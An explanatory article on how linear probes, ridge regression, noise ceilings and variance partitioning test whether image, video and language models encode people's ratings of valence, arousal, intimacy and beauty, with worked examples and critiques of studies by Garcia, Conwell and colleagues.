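# Linear probes and variance partitioning as tests of whether a model encodes social and emotional attributes

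## Embeddings, human ratings and what it means to encode an attribute

Linear probes and variance partitioning are statistical methods for finding out what information a neural network's internal states contain. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both use them, and some recent work applies them to attributes the network was not trained to recognise. For example, TimeSformer is a video model that learned to name actions from Kinetics-400, a large collection of clips with action labels. Those labels include hugging but not intimacy, and nothing in the model's training rewarded it for distinguishing a tender embrace from a stiff one. Researchers can still test whether the numbers it computes on the way to labelling a three-second clip of two people embracing can be used to predict how intimate the scene looks to people.

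A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, count every distinct computational submodule as a layer, so a single model produces many embeddings of the same video clip. They compress each embedding to about 4,700 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between clips. The individual numbers have no predefined meanings, and any information about intimacy is probably spread over many of them.

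What a layer computes depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights step by step to improve a score, and the *training objective* is the rule for computing that score. TimeSformer is trained to give the right action label. Other video models are trained to fill in hidden parts of a clip, or to predict the embedding of one part from another. None of these objectives includes ratings of intimacy, so intimacy is an *unseen attribute* for all of these models. A model that learns action labels may still pick up something about intimacy, because clips labeled "hugging" presumably look more intimate, on average, than clips labeled "arm wrestling".

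To find out what a model already contains, researchers keep it *frozen*, meaning they don't change its weights while they study its embeddings. If the weights could change during the test, success might show only that the model can learn about intimacy from the ratings.

### How an attribute becomes a number

No instrument measures intimacy, so researchers ask people to rate it. In *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral visual pathway*, McMahon, Bonner and Isik (2023) collected ratings of 250 silent clips of two people doing everyday things, and several later studies of video models rely on these ratings. They recruited American raters online. Each person typically watched 40 clips and rated a single attribute on a scale from one to five. The researchers dropped 225 people with incomplete data, 41 who had used only one or two of the five options, and 62 whose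 correlation with the other raters was more than three standard deviations from the average. They rescaled the remaining ratings to run from zero to one and averaged them for each clip. Garcia and colleagues report that each average includes ratings from at least ten people.

Researchers usually also standardise each attribute by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Garcia and Isik (2025) did this across clips in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, where they tested video models for five attributes after fine-tuning them on people's judgments of which clips are alike. If the average clip scores 0.50 for intimacy and the standard deviation is 0.20, a clip at 0.80 becomes +1.5.

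The five attributes are valence, arousal, communication, intimacy and dominance. For *valence*, McMahon and colleagues asked whether the action was unpleasant or pleasant, and for *arousal* whether it was calm or emotionally intense. For *communication*, they asked whether the people were communicating, though the five-point scale and the averaging make the rating a matter of degree. Garcia and Isik describe *intimacy* as how intimate or personal the interaction is, and *dominance* as "power dynamics between people". The description of dominance gives little detail, and a single number per clip can't show which person seems to have the upper hand, only that one of them does.

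*One-Minute Silent Video Clips*, a database of 160 films, helps to distinguish valence from arousal, which are easily confused. Arousal was high at both ends of the valence scale and low in the middle, averaging 5.60 for unpleasant films, 5.38 for pleasant films and 4.39 for neutral ones. A street fight and a wedding dance could therefore get the same arousal score despite having opposite valence. Studies can also use the same name for an attribute but ask raters different questions. The scales in *NEVi*, a set of negative emotional videos, run from "unhappy" to "happy" and from "relaxed" to "stimulated". Those words describe a feeling, whereas McMahon and colleagues asked about the action.

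The model therefore has to predict raters' average impression, which may not match the actual relationship. Two people who dislike each other can look intimate in a clip, and a devoted couple may score low while washing dishes. The average also depends on who the raters are. Garcia and Isik warn that their similarity judgments from participants at a US university may not carry over to other populations, and the same caution applies to ratings from American adults. Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the raters score a clip 1 and the other half score it 5, it gets the same average as a clip that everyone scores 3.

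### Scoring a prediction

Once every clip has a rating and a prediction, the usual score is the *Pearson correlation*, r. With x for the ratings, y for the predictions and bars for their means,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. If four clips have ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and predictions 2, 1, 4, 3, the numerator is 3 and the denominator is 5, so r = 0.6.

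*Explained variance*, R², is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − y)² / Σ(x − x̄)².

In the four-clip example, every prediction misses by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4, against a total variation of 5, and R² = 0.20. Squaring the correlation (r = 0.6) gives 0.36 instead. The two figures are equal when an ordinary regression is scored on the data used to fit it, but they can differ greatly on new data. Adding 10 to all four predictions leaves r at 0.6 but lowers R² to about −80. The difference matters because some studies report a squared correlation as "R²". Garcia and Isik do this for their similarity results, squaring a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values.

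A score means little unless it comes from *held-out data*, examples that were not used to fit the predictor. Garcia and colleagues fit on 200 clips and test on the other 50. With about 4,700 numbers per clip and only 200 clips, an unconstrained linear model can generally reproduce all 200 ratings exactly, even if they have been randomly shuffled. With shuffled ratings, its correlation would be 1.0 on the clips it was fitted to and around zero on the rest. Garcia and colleagues also standardise using means and standard deviations from the 200 training clips alone, so the held-out clips don't influence the fit. Garcia and Isik standardised their ratings over all 250 clips, which doesn't affect the correlation because shifting and rescaling the ratings leaves r unchanged.

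The ratings contain noise, which no model can predict. To estimate how much, researchers split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings for each clip, and correlate the two sets of averages across clips. This correlation, r, is the *split-half reliability*. It understates the reliability of the full group's averages, because averages over fewer raters are noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the full group's reliability as 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.60 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.75.

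A *noise ceiling* is an estimate, based on this kind of agreement, of the best score any model could reach. The ceiling for Garcia and Isik's similarity judgments is 0.213. The two halves of the judgments must have correlated at about 0.30, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.46, and squaring that gives 0.213. A model that scores 0.165 on the same measure, though low in absolute terms, has reached more than three-quarters of the ceiling.

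Such percentages are approximate, because the ceiling can be set too low. Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022), in *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, report an experiment in which their predictors scored 0.06 against a split-half figure of 0.04, which they attribute to the low reliability of the data. Split-half figures tend to underestimate the ceiling because they compare two noisy averages, while a good model's predictions need not contain any rater noise. On the textbook assumptions, a perfect model could reach a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with ratings that have a reliability of 0.75. Ceilings also differ between attributes. In the same experiment, people agreed most about sociality and least about arousal, so the same raw correlation would have been a larger share of the ceiling for arousal than for sociality.

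### Three meanings of "encodes"

A researcher who gets a good held-out score may write that the model "encodes" intimacy. This can mean at least three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that intimacy is *decodable* from the embedding by some method, however complicated. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes this idea in terms of mutual information, meaning that knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute. If half of all clips look intimate and the embedding determines which half a clip belongs to, it carries one bit of information about intimacy. This is a very low standard, and meeting it doesn't show that a model understands intimacy. Even the video file meets it, since people form their impressions by watching the video, and a powerful enough decoder could learn to predict those impressions from raw pixels.

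A stronger claim is that intimacy is *linearly decodable*. Here the predictor may only multiply each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and add up the results:

predicted intimacy = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ,

where the z's are the embedding and b is a constant. A model that does this is a *linear probe*. The restriction keeps the probe from doing the hard work itself. If a weighted sum is enough, then the network has already brought the attribute into a form that is easy to read off, which raw pixels presumably have not.

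Yetman describes a case in which the restriction to linear probes changed the result. Li and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its embeddings. When they labelled each square black, white or empty, only non-linear probes worked. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the same model, and a linear probe worked. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot express that combination. So a linear probe's failure may reflect how the researcher defined the attribute.

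The strongest claim is that the model *uses* information about intimacy to produce its output. For TimeSformer, this would mean that altering that information inside the network changes the action label, say from "hugging" to "shaking hands". Yetman illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a printed map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory where it was printed, but people use only the information about the streets to find their way.

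A probe can test the two claims about decoding. It cannot test whether the network uses the information, because the probe is an added component and the network may not use what the probe decodes. Testing that requires intervening on the network. Yetman holds that a well-chosen probe can also show that the information is *exploitable*, meaning that the network's later layers could use it, not that they do. That seems reasonable for a linear probe, since those layers also work largely through weighted sums.

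A probe's success on held-out clips is good evidence that the embedding contains the information, but failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a richer probe might have found it, or 200 clips may have been too few to estimate the weights. Success also does not show which property the probe is detecting. In McMahon and colleagues' clips, how far two people face each other partly predicts how communicative they look, so a probe for communication might be detecting little more than the angle of their bodies. Yetman's answer to this kind of worry is that the embedding would still carry information about the attribute, only indirectly. That is correct as a defence of decodability, but it does not support the claim that the model has come to represent communication as such. Garcia and Isik write in their abstract that the fine-tuned models "develop interpretable social-affective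 attributes", while in their results section they describe a structure that training makes "linearly accessible". A linear probe can directly support the second description, but the first needs more evidence.

Variance partitioning tests whether one source explains something that another does not. The sources might be a video model's embedding of a clip and a *caption embedding*, which is a language model's embedding of a written description of the same clip. Even if intimacy can be decoded equally well from both, the video embedding might add nothing to the caption embedding. The video embedding could also score worse and still explain a part of people's responses that no caption explains. Dima and colleagues applied the method to human judgments, testing whether features such as valence and arousal explain which actions people find similar when the regression also includes visual features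 and the type of action.

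## Ridge probes: predicting feelings about images from networks trained to recognise objects

Most linear probes in this field use *ridge regression*, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used it to test whether 180 neural networks that process images contain information about how people feel when they look at photographs. The study centres on 72 networks that learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. ImageNet's labels include dog breeds and types of furniture, but not whether a picture is pleasant or beautiful, so valence, arousal and beauty are all unseen attributes for these networks.

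Most of the human ratings come from OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. A group of 822 people rated valence and arousal, and another 751 rated beauty. Each image's average beauty rating comes from about a hundred people, compared with at least ten for each video clip in the previous section, so it contains much less noise. A second set of more than 500 images covers art, faces, landscapes, and building interiors and exteriors, and has ratings only for beauty.

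### From a photograph to a predicted rating

The procedure starts by running every photograph through a network and recording what each layer computes. Many layers produce a grid of values for each of dozens of filters, and Conwell and colleagues join these grids into one list. For the first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list contains about 800,000 numbers per photograph.

*Sparse random projection* shortens the lists by replacing each one with a smaller set of random mixtures of its entries. If a layer has a million numbers, each new number is the sum of about 1,000 of them, picked at random, with about half of the signs flipped and the total multiplied by a constant. This step doesn't use the ratings, so it can't bias the features towards predicting them.

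A mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a safe length for the new lists. To keep the squared distance between every pair of n images within a fraction ε of its original value, it is enough to keep

p ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

numbers per image. For 900 images and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 27.2 and the denominator is 0.00467, so p is about 5,830. The length of the original list doesn't matter. For 250 images the same formula gives about 4,730, which is presumably why Garcia and colleagues compressed their video embeddings to about 4,700 numbers. The projection mainly saves computing time. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, use the same procedure and describe this step as largely optional, because earlier work found that the full lists predict about equally well.

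Conwell and colleagues then fit a ridge regression to 899 of the photographs and predict the rating of the one left out. They repeat this until every photograph has a prediction from a regression that didn't use its rating, a method called *leave-one-out cross-validation*, and correlate the 900 predictions with the 900 average ratings. They do this for each layer and use the highest correlation as the network's score. This inflates the score slightly, because they use the same photographs to choose the layer and to score it (see the next section).

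### Why the regression needs a penalty

Let X be a table with one row per photograph and one column per feature, and let y be the list of ratings. Conwell and colleagues standardise both. The probe needs a list of weights, w, that makes Xw close to y. Ordinary regression minimises the squared errors alone, and with 5,830 weights and only 899 ratings, infinitely many choices generally fit perfectly. Ridge regression instead minimises

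Σ(y − Xw)² + λΣw²,

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here Xᵀ is the table X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When features outnumber examples, XᵀX has no inverse. Adding λ to each diagonal entry makes the matrix invertible, so the solution is unique.

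Suppose there is only one feature, with values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for five images, and the ratings minus their mean are −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1. Then Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 8. With one feature, the formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), so the weight is 8/10 = 0.8 with no penalty and 8/20 = 0.4 with λ = 10. The smaller weight fits these five images worse, with a total squared error of 5.2 instead of 3.6. But with λ = 10, its penalty term λw² is 1.6 instead of 6.4, so the sum that ridge regression minimises is 6.8 instead of 10.

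Halving the only weight halves every prediction and leaves the correlation unchanged. With many features, the penalty can change the correlation, because it affects some combinations of features more than others. If a second feature is an exact copy of the first and there is no penalty, any two weights that add up to 0.8 fit equally well, including 1,000.8 and −1,000. Those weights would give an absurd prediction for a new image in which the two features differed even slightly. With a very small λ, ridge regression chooses weights of almost exactly 0.4 each, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares.

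More generally, ridge regression shrinks weights most for patterns of features that barely vary from image to image, where a few noisy ratings could otherwise produce a huge weight. If the images' variation along one of the main directions of the data has a sum of squares d², ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight in that direction by d²/(d² + λ), which is 10/20 in the one-feature example. Directions where d² is much larger than λ therefore keep nearly all of their weight.

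The same solution has another form, which *Ridge Regularization* (2020) derives for the case of far more features than examples. At the minimum, the slope of the penalised error is zero, which means that Xᵀ(y − Xw) = λw. The weights are therefore Xᵀα for some list α with one number per training image, and substituting this back gives

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The matrix to invert now has one row per photograph, so it is 899 by 899 instead of 5,830 by 5,830. In this form, the probe's prediction for a new photograph is a sum over the training photographs. Each training photograph contributes its number in α multiplied by how similar its features are to those of the new photograph. The probe therefore predicts that people will feel about a photograph roughly as they felt about photographs with similar features.

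### Choosing the penalty

If λ is too small, the weights fit noise in the ratings, and if it is too large, they shrink so far that the probe misses real patterns. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the standard way to choose λ, *K-fold cross-validation*. The researcher divides the examples into K groups, fits the regression on all but one, and measures the error on the group left out. The researcher repeats this for each group and each candidate λ, then chooses the λ with the lowest average error.

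Conwell and colleagues tried ridge penalties from 0.1 to 1,000,000 on AlexNet, an older object-recognition network that they then left out of the main analysis. A penalty of 10,000 gave the smallest cross-validated error averaged over layers, and they used it for every layer of every other network. Using a single penalty stops them from tuning it to favour particular networks, but it may also understate some scores, because one value can't suit every layer.

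A penalty of 10,000 is less severe than it looks next to the 10 in the worked example, because the data are on a different scale. With 900 photographs and 5,830 standardised features, the total sum of squares is about 5.2 million, spread over at most 899 directions. An average direction therefore has a d² of about 5,800 and keeps 37% of its weight. A direction with 1% of the total variation keeps 84%, and one with a hundredth of the average d² keeps less than 1%. The researchers used *RidgeCV*, a function in the scikit-learn software library that by default tries only penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10. On these data, even a penalty of 10 would leave an average direction with 99.8% of its weight, so the defaults would produce a nearly unpenalised regression.

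Leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one regression per layer, fitted to all 900 images, rather than 900 separate ones. If an image has rating y and this regression predicts ŷ, its error when left out is (y − ŷ)/(1 − h), where h measures how much the image's own rating affects its prediction. In the worked example with λ = 10, the last image has x = 2, y = 1, ŷ = 0.8 and h = 4/20 = 0.2. Its error when left out is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the prediction without it would be 0.75. Refitting the regression to the other four images gives a weight of 6/16 = 0.375 and the same prediction, 2 × 0.375 = 0.75.

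### How well the probes predict

The average correlation over the 72 object-recognition networks was 0.688 for arousal, 0.663 for valence and 0.746 for beauty. On the second image set, the average for beauty was 0.671. To correct for noise in the ratings, Conwell and colleagues divide the squared correlation by the square of the ratings' split-half reliability. They call the result the share of *explainable variance* that a network explains. For arousal, the reliability is 0.963, so this share is 0.688²/0.963² = 0.473/0.927, or about 0.51.

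This correction gives higher scores than the textbook one, which divides by the reliability itself, the squared correlation that a perfect model would reach. Dividing by the square of the reliability would give a perfect model a score above 1, and on the second image set that score would be 1/0.862, or 1.16. The last column of the table shows the results with the textbook correction.

| Ratings | Mean correlation | Reliability | Corrected score in Conwell and colleagues | Textbook correction |
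|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 0.963 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Beauty, second set | 0.671 | 0.862 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The choice of correction hardly matters for OASIS, where the ratings are very reliable, but it matters for the second set. With the textbook correction, the average network explains about 51% of the explainable variance across the four sets of ratings, down from 53.5%. The evidence that networks explain a majority of it therefore comes mainly from the better ones. The best network with purely visual training, a version of ConvNeXt that learned from 14 million labelled images, scored 0.729 on the original measure and stays well above half under either correction.

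Conwell and colleagues also compare the networks with individual people by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The average network predicted the group's ratings better than 78% of individuals did for arousal, 74% for beauty and only 17% for valence. (The mean human correlations printed in the paper, 0.643 for valence and 0.752 for beauty, don't fit these percentages and appear to have been swapped.) This comparison favours the networks, because the probe's weights are fitted to averages over many people, while each person's ratings reflect personal taste and momentary carelessness.

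### What training adds

A probe with thousands of features might do well on almost any rich description of an image. To check this, Conwell and colleagues repeated the analysis on copies of the 72 networks with random weights. An *untrained network* has the same layers and produces the same number of features, but it has learned nothing from ImageNet. No untrained copy beat its trained counterpart for any attribute. The average gap was 7.43 on Hedges' g, a measure that expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The penalty of 10,000 may suit trained networks better than untrained ones, but that is unlikely to account for so wide a gap. Training evidently produces features that make feelings easier to predict. (Control tasks, which a later section explains, keep the network and change the labels instead.)

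The useful features appear late in the network. On a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last), the best layer for OASIS averaged 0.93 for arousal and about 0.96 for valence and beauty. The correlation rose by 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last. Early layers of such networks mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, whereas late layers separate kinds of object.

Some training tasks also helped more than others. The Taskonomy project trained 24 networks with the same architecture on the same images, mostly of indoor scenes. Each network learned a different task, such as detecting edges, estimating depth or recognising objects. The networks trained to recognise objects and scenes ranked in the top two for all four sets of ratings. All 24 did considerably worse than ImageNet networks with the same architecture, which suggests that the variety of the training images matters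 too.

Probes worked about as well on networks trained without labels. Another 22 networks learned from ImageNet's images alone, typically by learning to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. Their average correlation was 0.688, against 0.685 for the networks that learned from labels. But Conwell and colleagues caution that such a network may still learn categories. If its features place all photographs of spiders close together, a probe can use that grouping even if nobody labelled the photographs "spider".

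Networks that learned from text as well as images scored higher still. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and its best version reached 0.870. To test whether language was responsible, Conwell and colleagues compared SLIP networks, which were all trained on the same 15 million images. Training on captions alone beat training on images alone by 0.04 to 0.05 at two of the three network sizes, and not at all at the third. Combining the two objectives beat either one at every size, but the largest SLIP network still scored 0.12 below CLIP's largest. Much of CLIP's advantage may therefore come from its larger collection of images.

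CLIP is also a poor test of whether a network can encode an attribute it wasn't trained on, because its training captions probably include many phrases like "a beautiful sunset", which may have served almost as labels for beauty. The same doubt applies to *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026), where CLIP features predicted ratings of 1,544 images with an R² of 0.865 for valence and 0.807 for arousal. ImageNet networks score lower, but their success is better evidence that a network can encode information about feelings without being trained on them.

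### Does perception account for the feeling?

Conwell and colleagues infer from these scores that perception may shape our feelings about what we see far more than many psychological theories suggest. Their networks have no bodies and no conscious thoughts, yet a weighted sum of the networks' features predicts most of the explainable variance in people's average ratings. Edward Vessel, one of the four researchers, makes the same argument in an interview, the RICC's *Exploring Emotion Through Visual Perception*, where he concludes that "affect may be more perceptual than many might have predicted".

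This inference is flawed because human feelings do enter the analysis, through the ratings used to fit the probe. Suppose OASIS contains a dozen photographs of snakes and people rate them as unpleasant. They may do so because snakes make their hearts race, because they know some snakes are venomous, or because the shape itself is unpleasant to look at. In each case the ratings are low and the network's features are similar across the snake photographs, so the probe predicts a low rating for a snake photograph left out of the fitting. The probe's score would be the same whichever explanation was true, so it can't show how much of the feeling comes from perception, bodily reaction or thought.

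Conwell and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the networks have learned "statistical proxies of affect", since a proxy goes along with the feeling but need not be part of it. They also have a partial reply, because they define perception broadly, as the processes that turn light into representations of external objects. By that definition, recognising a snake is perception, and a probe that relies on recognising snakes relies on perceptual information. But the definition doesn't explain why snakes are unpleasant, and the probe's weights explain it only in the sense that they record which features go with low ratings.

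Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument, which they call *representational sufficiency*. If a linear probe predicts beauty ratings well, the brain's way of judging beauty need not be more complicated than a weighted sum of features like these. That conclusion is reasonable, and it is interesting because many theories treat beauty as a product of elaborate thought. But a weighted sum could be enough to predict the ratings even if the brain produces them in some other way.

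The depth of the best layers and the success of object and scene recognition both suggest that much of the prediction comes from recognising what is in the picture. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing each OASIS photograph with a machine-written caption and predicting beauty from a language model's embedding of the caption. Their best combination of captioning system and language model explained 60% of the explainable variance, nearly three-quarters of the 83% explained by a CLIP embedding of the photograph itself. With an earlier, weaker set of captions, simple word counts explained 19% and a language model's embedding explained 39%, so the prediction depended on more than isolated words. Some captions may have contained words of praise, which would exaggerate the role of content. These scores also don't show how far the captions and the images explain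 the same part of the ratings, which variance partitioning can estimate.

Conwell and colleagues also fitted probes to the beauty of one kind of picture and tested them on others. Probes fitted to landscapes in one image set reached correlations of 0.45 and 0.47 with the beauty of landscapes in the other. Probes fitted to landscapes in the second set averaged 0.31 across the OASIS categories, and those fitted to faces averaged only 0.06. If the networks had one general direction for beauty, a probe fitted to faces should have found at least part of it. The low correlation for faces therefore suggests that the probes mostly learn what makes faces or landscapes beautiful in particular. This evidence is not conclusive, because a small set of faces leaves most of the probe's weights poorly determined for anything that isn't a face.

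The results within categories count against the simplest form of the objection, that the probe only learns that scenery is pleasant and spiders are not. Among OASIS scenes alone, the average correlation over the three attributes was 0.756, higher than the 0.70 for the whole set. For the beauty of faces in the second set, it was 0.884. The lowest figures were 0.608 for OASIS photographs of people and 0.451 for art. People disagree more about art, which makes the average ratings noisier, but some differences between categories remained where the ratings were about equally reliable. The low score for people matters for studies of social video because all their clips show people.

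Even so, a category such as "scene" can include both sunny beaches and burnt-out buildings. In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) used a narrower set of images, predicting how much fear 313 spider-related images arouse in people who are afraid of spiders. They changed the networks' weights during training, so they did not test frozen embeddings. Their best single model reached an R² of 0.61, and averaging several models' predictions raised it to 0.66, against a ceiling of about 0.97. The images ranged from empty cobwebs to spiders on people, and heatmaps showed that the areas that most raised the predicted fear centred on the spiders. Images within a narrow category can therefore still differ in content that a model can use.

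Researchers need specially designed images to separate content from appearance. In *Contour features predict valence and threat judgements in scenes*, the shapes of contours predicted the valence of photographs but explained a fairly low share of the variance. The researchers suspected that the photographs' content had biased even this result, so they moved on to artificial line drawings with no recognisable content. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) takes a similar approach to beauty. Ugly pictures on the web often show upsetting things, so the researchers started with images that had as little meaning as possible and asked people to make them ugly by adjusting their visual features.

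Some evidence of this kind supports Conwell and colleagues. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes a model that predicts valence from colour and composition without recognising objects. After training on nearly 8,000 photographs, it also predicted people's feelings about abstract paintings, more accurately than it did for realistic pictures. When people saw realistic pictures upside down for a tenth of a second, their feelings moved closer to the model's predictions. This is better evidence for a perceptual source of feeling than a high probe score, because the experimenters made the pictures harder to recognise and people's feelings shifted. It also suggests that colour and composition matter less when people have time to see what a picture shows.

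Another reason to be cautious about the word "majority" is that averaging over a hundred or so people removes most of what is personal in their reactions, such as a childhood memory or a bad mood on the day. This leaves the part that depends on the picture, which is the only part a network given just the picture could predict. When Conwell and colleagues fitted probes to individual people instead, the average correlations fell to 0.43 for beauty, 0.40 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. For beauty, individual correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.67. These figures understate what the networks could predict, because each person had rated only about 224 photographs and a single person's ratings are noisier than an average. But people whose tastes were closer to the group's were also easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two for beauty.

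## Ratings of social videos: 350 models compared on 50 held-out clips

Photographs of people gave the lowest correlations of any OASIS category, and a photograph can't show an interaction unfolding. Garcia and colleagues fitted similar probes to silent video clips of two people, comparing 348 image models, 8 video models and more than twenty language models. The image and video models processed the clips, while the language models processed human-written captions.

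### The clips, ratings and captions

McMahon and colleagues took the clips from Moments in Time, a collection of a million three-second videos sorted by action. They kept videos of everyday actions with exactly two people in them, and discarded staged scenes, animations and videos with cuts or watermarks. Raters then judged the remaining 720. People who were acting together tended to be close together, with a correlation of −0.4 between joint action and distance, so a probe could partly predict joint action from distance alone. To weaken this correlation, they removed 220 videos of people who were both close together and acting jointly, which brought it to −0.3. They then dropped videos with a lot of camera movement and ended up with 250.

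They split these clips at random into 200 for training and 50 for testing, and redrew the split until the two sets looked similar in how many clips were indoors, how large the spaces were and how much people acted together. They do not list valence or arousal among the ratings they checked. If the test clips cover a narrower range of arousal than the training clips, every model's correlation for arousal will be lower.

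Garcia and colleagues used eight of the ratings. Three describe the layout of the scene: its size ("spatial expanse"), the distance between the two people and how much they face each other. The other five are whether anyone is using an object, whether the people are acting jointly, whether they are communicating, valence and arousal. McMahon and colleagues had also collected ratings of intimacy and dominance, but left them out of their main analysis because these ratings didn't consistently predict brain activity. Garcia and Isik returned to both in their later study of the same clips.

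To collect captions, Garcia and colleagues recruited 150 native English speakers online and asked each to describe 12 clips in one sentence per clip. Two of the 12 were the same for everyone. The researchers used a language model to compare the captions of these two clips and excluded people whose descriptions were very different from everyone else's. They did not use that language model again. Each clip received at least five captions, and its caption embedding is the average of their embeddings.

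For image models, they averaged the embeddings of seven frames from each clip. A single frame gave almost identical results in early tests. The averages contain no information about the order of the frames, so an image model can't distinguish a person sitting down from one standing up. Video models process the frames as a sequence.

### Keeping the test clips out of the fitting

Garcia and colleagues used only the training clips to standardise the data and to choose the ridge penalty and the layer. They chose among seven penalties by leave-one-out cross-validation. For the layer, they used four-fold cross-validation with 50 training clips in each fold, then evaluated the layer with the highest correlation on the test clips. They chose the layer separately for each rating, so a model's scores for valence and arousal may come from different layers.

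Choosing the layer on the test clips would have inflated the scores. Suppose a model has ten layers, and each would reach a correlation of 0.40 if there were an unlimited number of clips. On 50 clips, the standard deviation of each score is about

(1 − r²)/√(n − 1) = 0.84/7 = 0.12.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score about 0.40 + 1.54 × 0.12 = 0.58, although no layer's true score is above 0.40. Real layers resemble one another, so they tend to score too high or too low together. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the inflation falls from 0.18 to about 0.08, which is still enough to reorder many of the models in this benchmark. With the 900 photographs of OASIS and a correlation of 0.69, even ten independent layers would inflate the best score by less than 0.03, so Conwell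 and colleagues could choose layers on the same photographs they used for scoring without distorting the results much.

Garcia and colleagues used a *permutation test* to find out how high a model could score by chance. They shuffled each model's 50 predictions among the clips and correlated them with the ratings again, repeating this 5,000 times. With 50 clips, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a single model needs a score of roughly 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

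They used the shuffles mainly to compare classes of model. For each shuffle, they recomputed the difference between, for example, the average language model and the average image model, and counted how often it was as large as the real difference. They applied the same shuffle to every model. This matters because many of the models make similar predictions. With a separate shuffle for each model, chance errors would mostly cancel out over 348 image models, and tiny differences would look significant. The test is still only approximate, because shuffling simulates models that can't predict the ratings, whereas the question is whether two classes that can predict them do so equally well.

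### Which models predicted which ratings

*Dynamic, social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and human behavior* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same benchmark, reports that models of every kind came close to human agreement for spatial expanse. This result is a check on the method because it shows that 200 training clips can be enough for a good probe. For the other ratings, image models fell well below human agreement.

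Language models took 28 of the top 30 places in the average over all eight ratings. The other two were image models. A large version of CLIP came 13th, and DeiT3, which learned from ImageNet's labels, came 29th. The table compares their correlations on the test clips.

| Rating | Range over the 28 language models | CLIP | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial expanse | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Distance between people | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
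| Facing each other | 0.26 to 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Using an object | 0.45 to 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Acting jointly | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Communicating | 0.31 to 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Valence | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Arousal | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

An image model was the best single model for each of the three layout ratings, though no class of model was significantly better on average. A language model was best for each of the other five ratings. On average, language models beat both image and video models for joint action and arousal. For valence they beat only image models, and for communicating and object use they had no significant advantage over either.

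The language models' lead is clearest for arousal and joint action, where even the weakest of the 28 did better than CLIP and DeiT3. DeiT3's 0.30 for arousal is barely above what chance can produce. Its 0.63 for valence is more interesting, because valence is an unseen attribute for DeiT3, though perhaps not for CLIP. For communicating, CLIP did better than about two-thirds of the language models, so the language models' advantage over vision models varies by social rating.

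The evidence about video models is less clear. Garcia and colleagues report in their results that video models predicted communicating, valence and arousal significantly better than image models did, but they write in their discussion that video models did not predict the behavioural ratings significantly better. The results section is probably more reliable because it is more specific and reports the tests, but the advantage was small enough for the researchers to describe it as both significant and not significant.

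Other differences between models mattered little. Convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image models, did about equally well, and so did networks trained with and without labels. A model's size correlated only weakly with its score (0.11 to 0.35).

### What the language models owe to the people who wrote the captions

Garcia and colleagues masked some of the words in each sentence to find out which ones the language models depended on. In "A mother scolds her son", for example, masking the nouns removes both people, and masking the verb removes the scolding. The researchers measured the drop in score as a share of the original score, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as 0.25.

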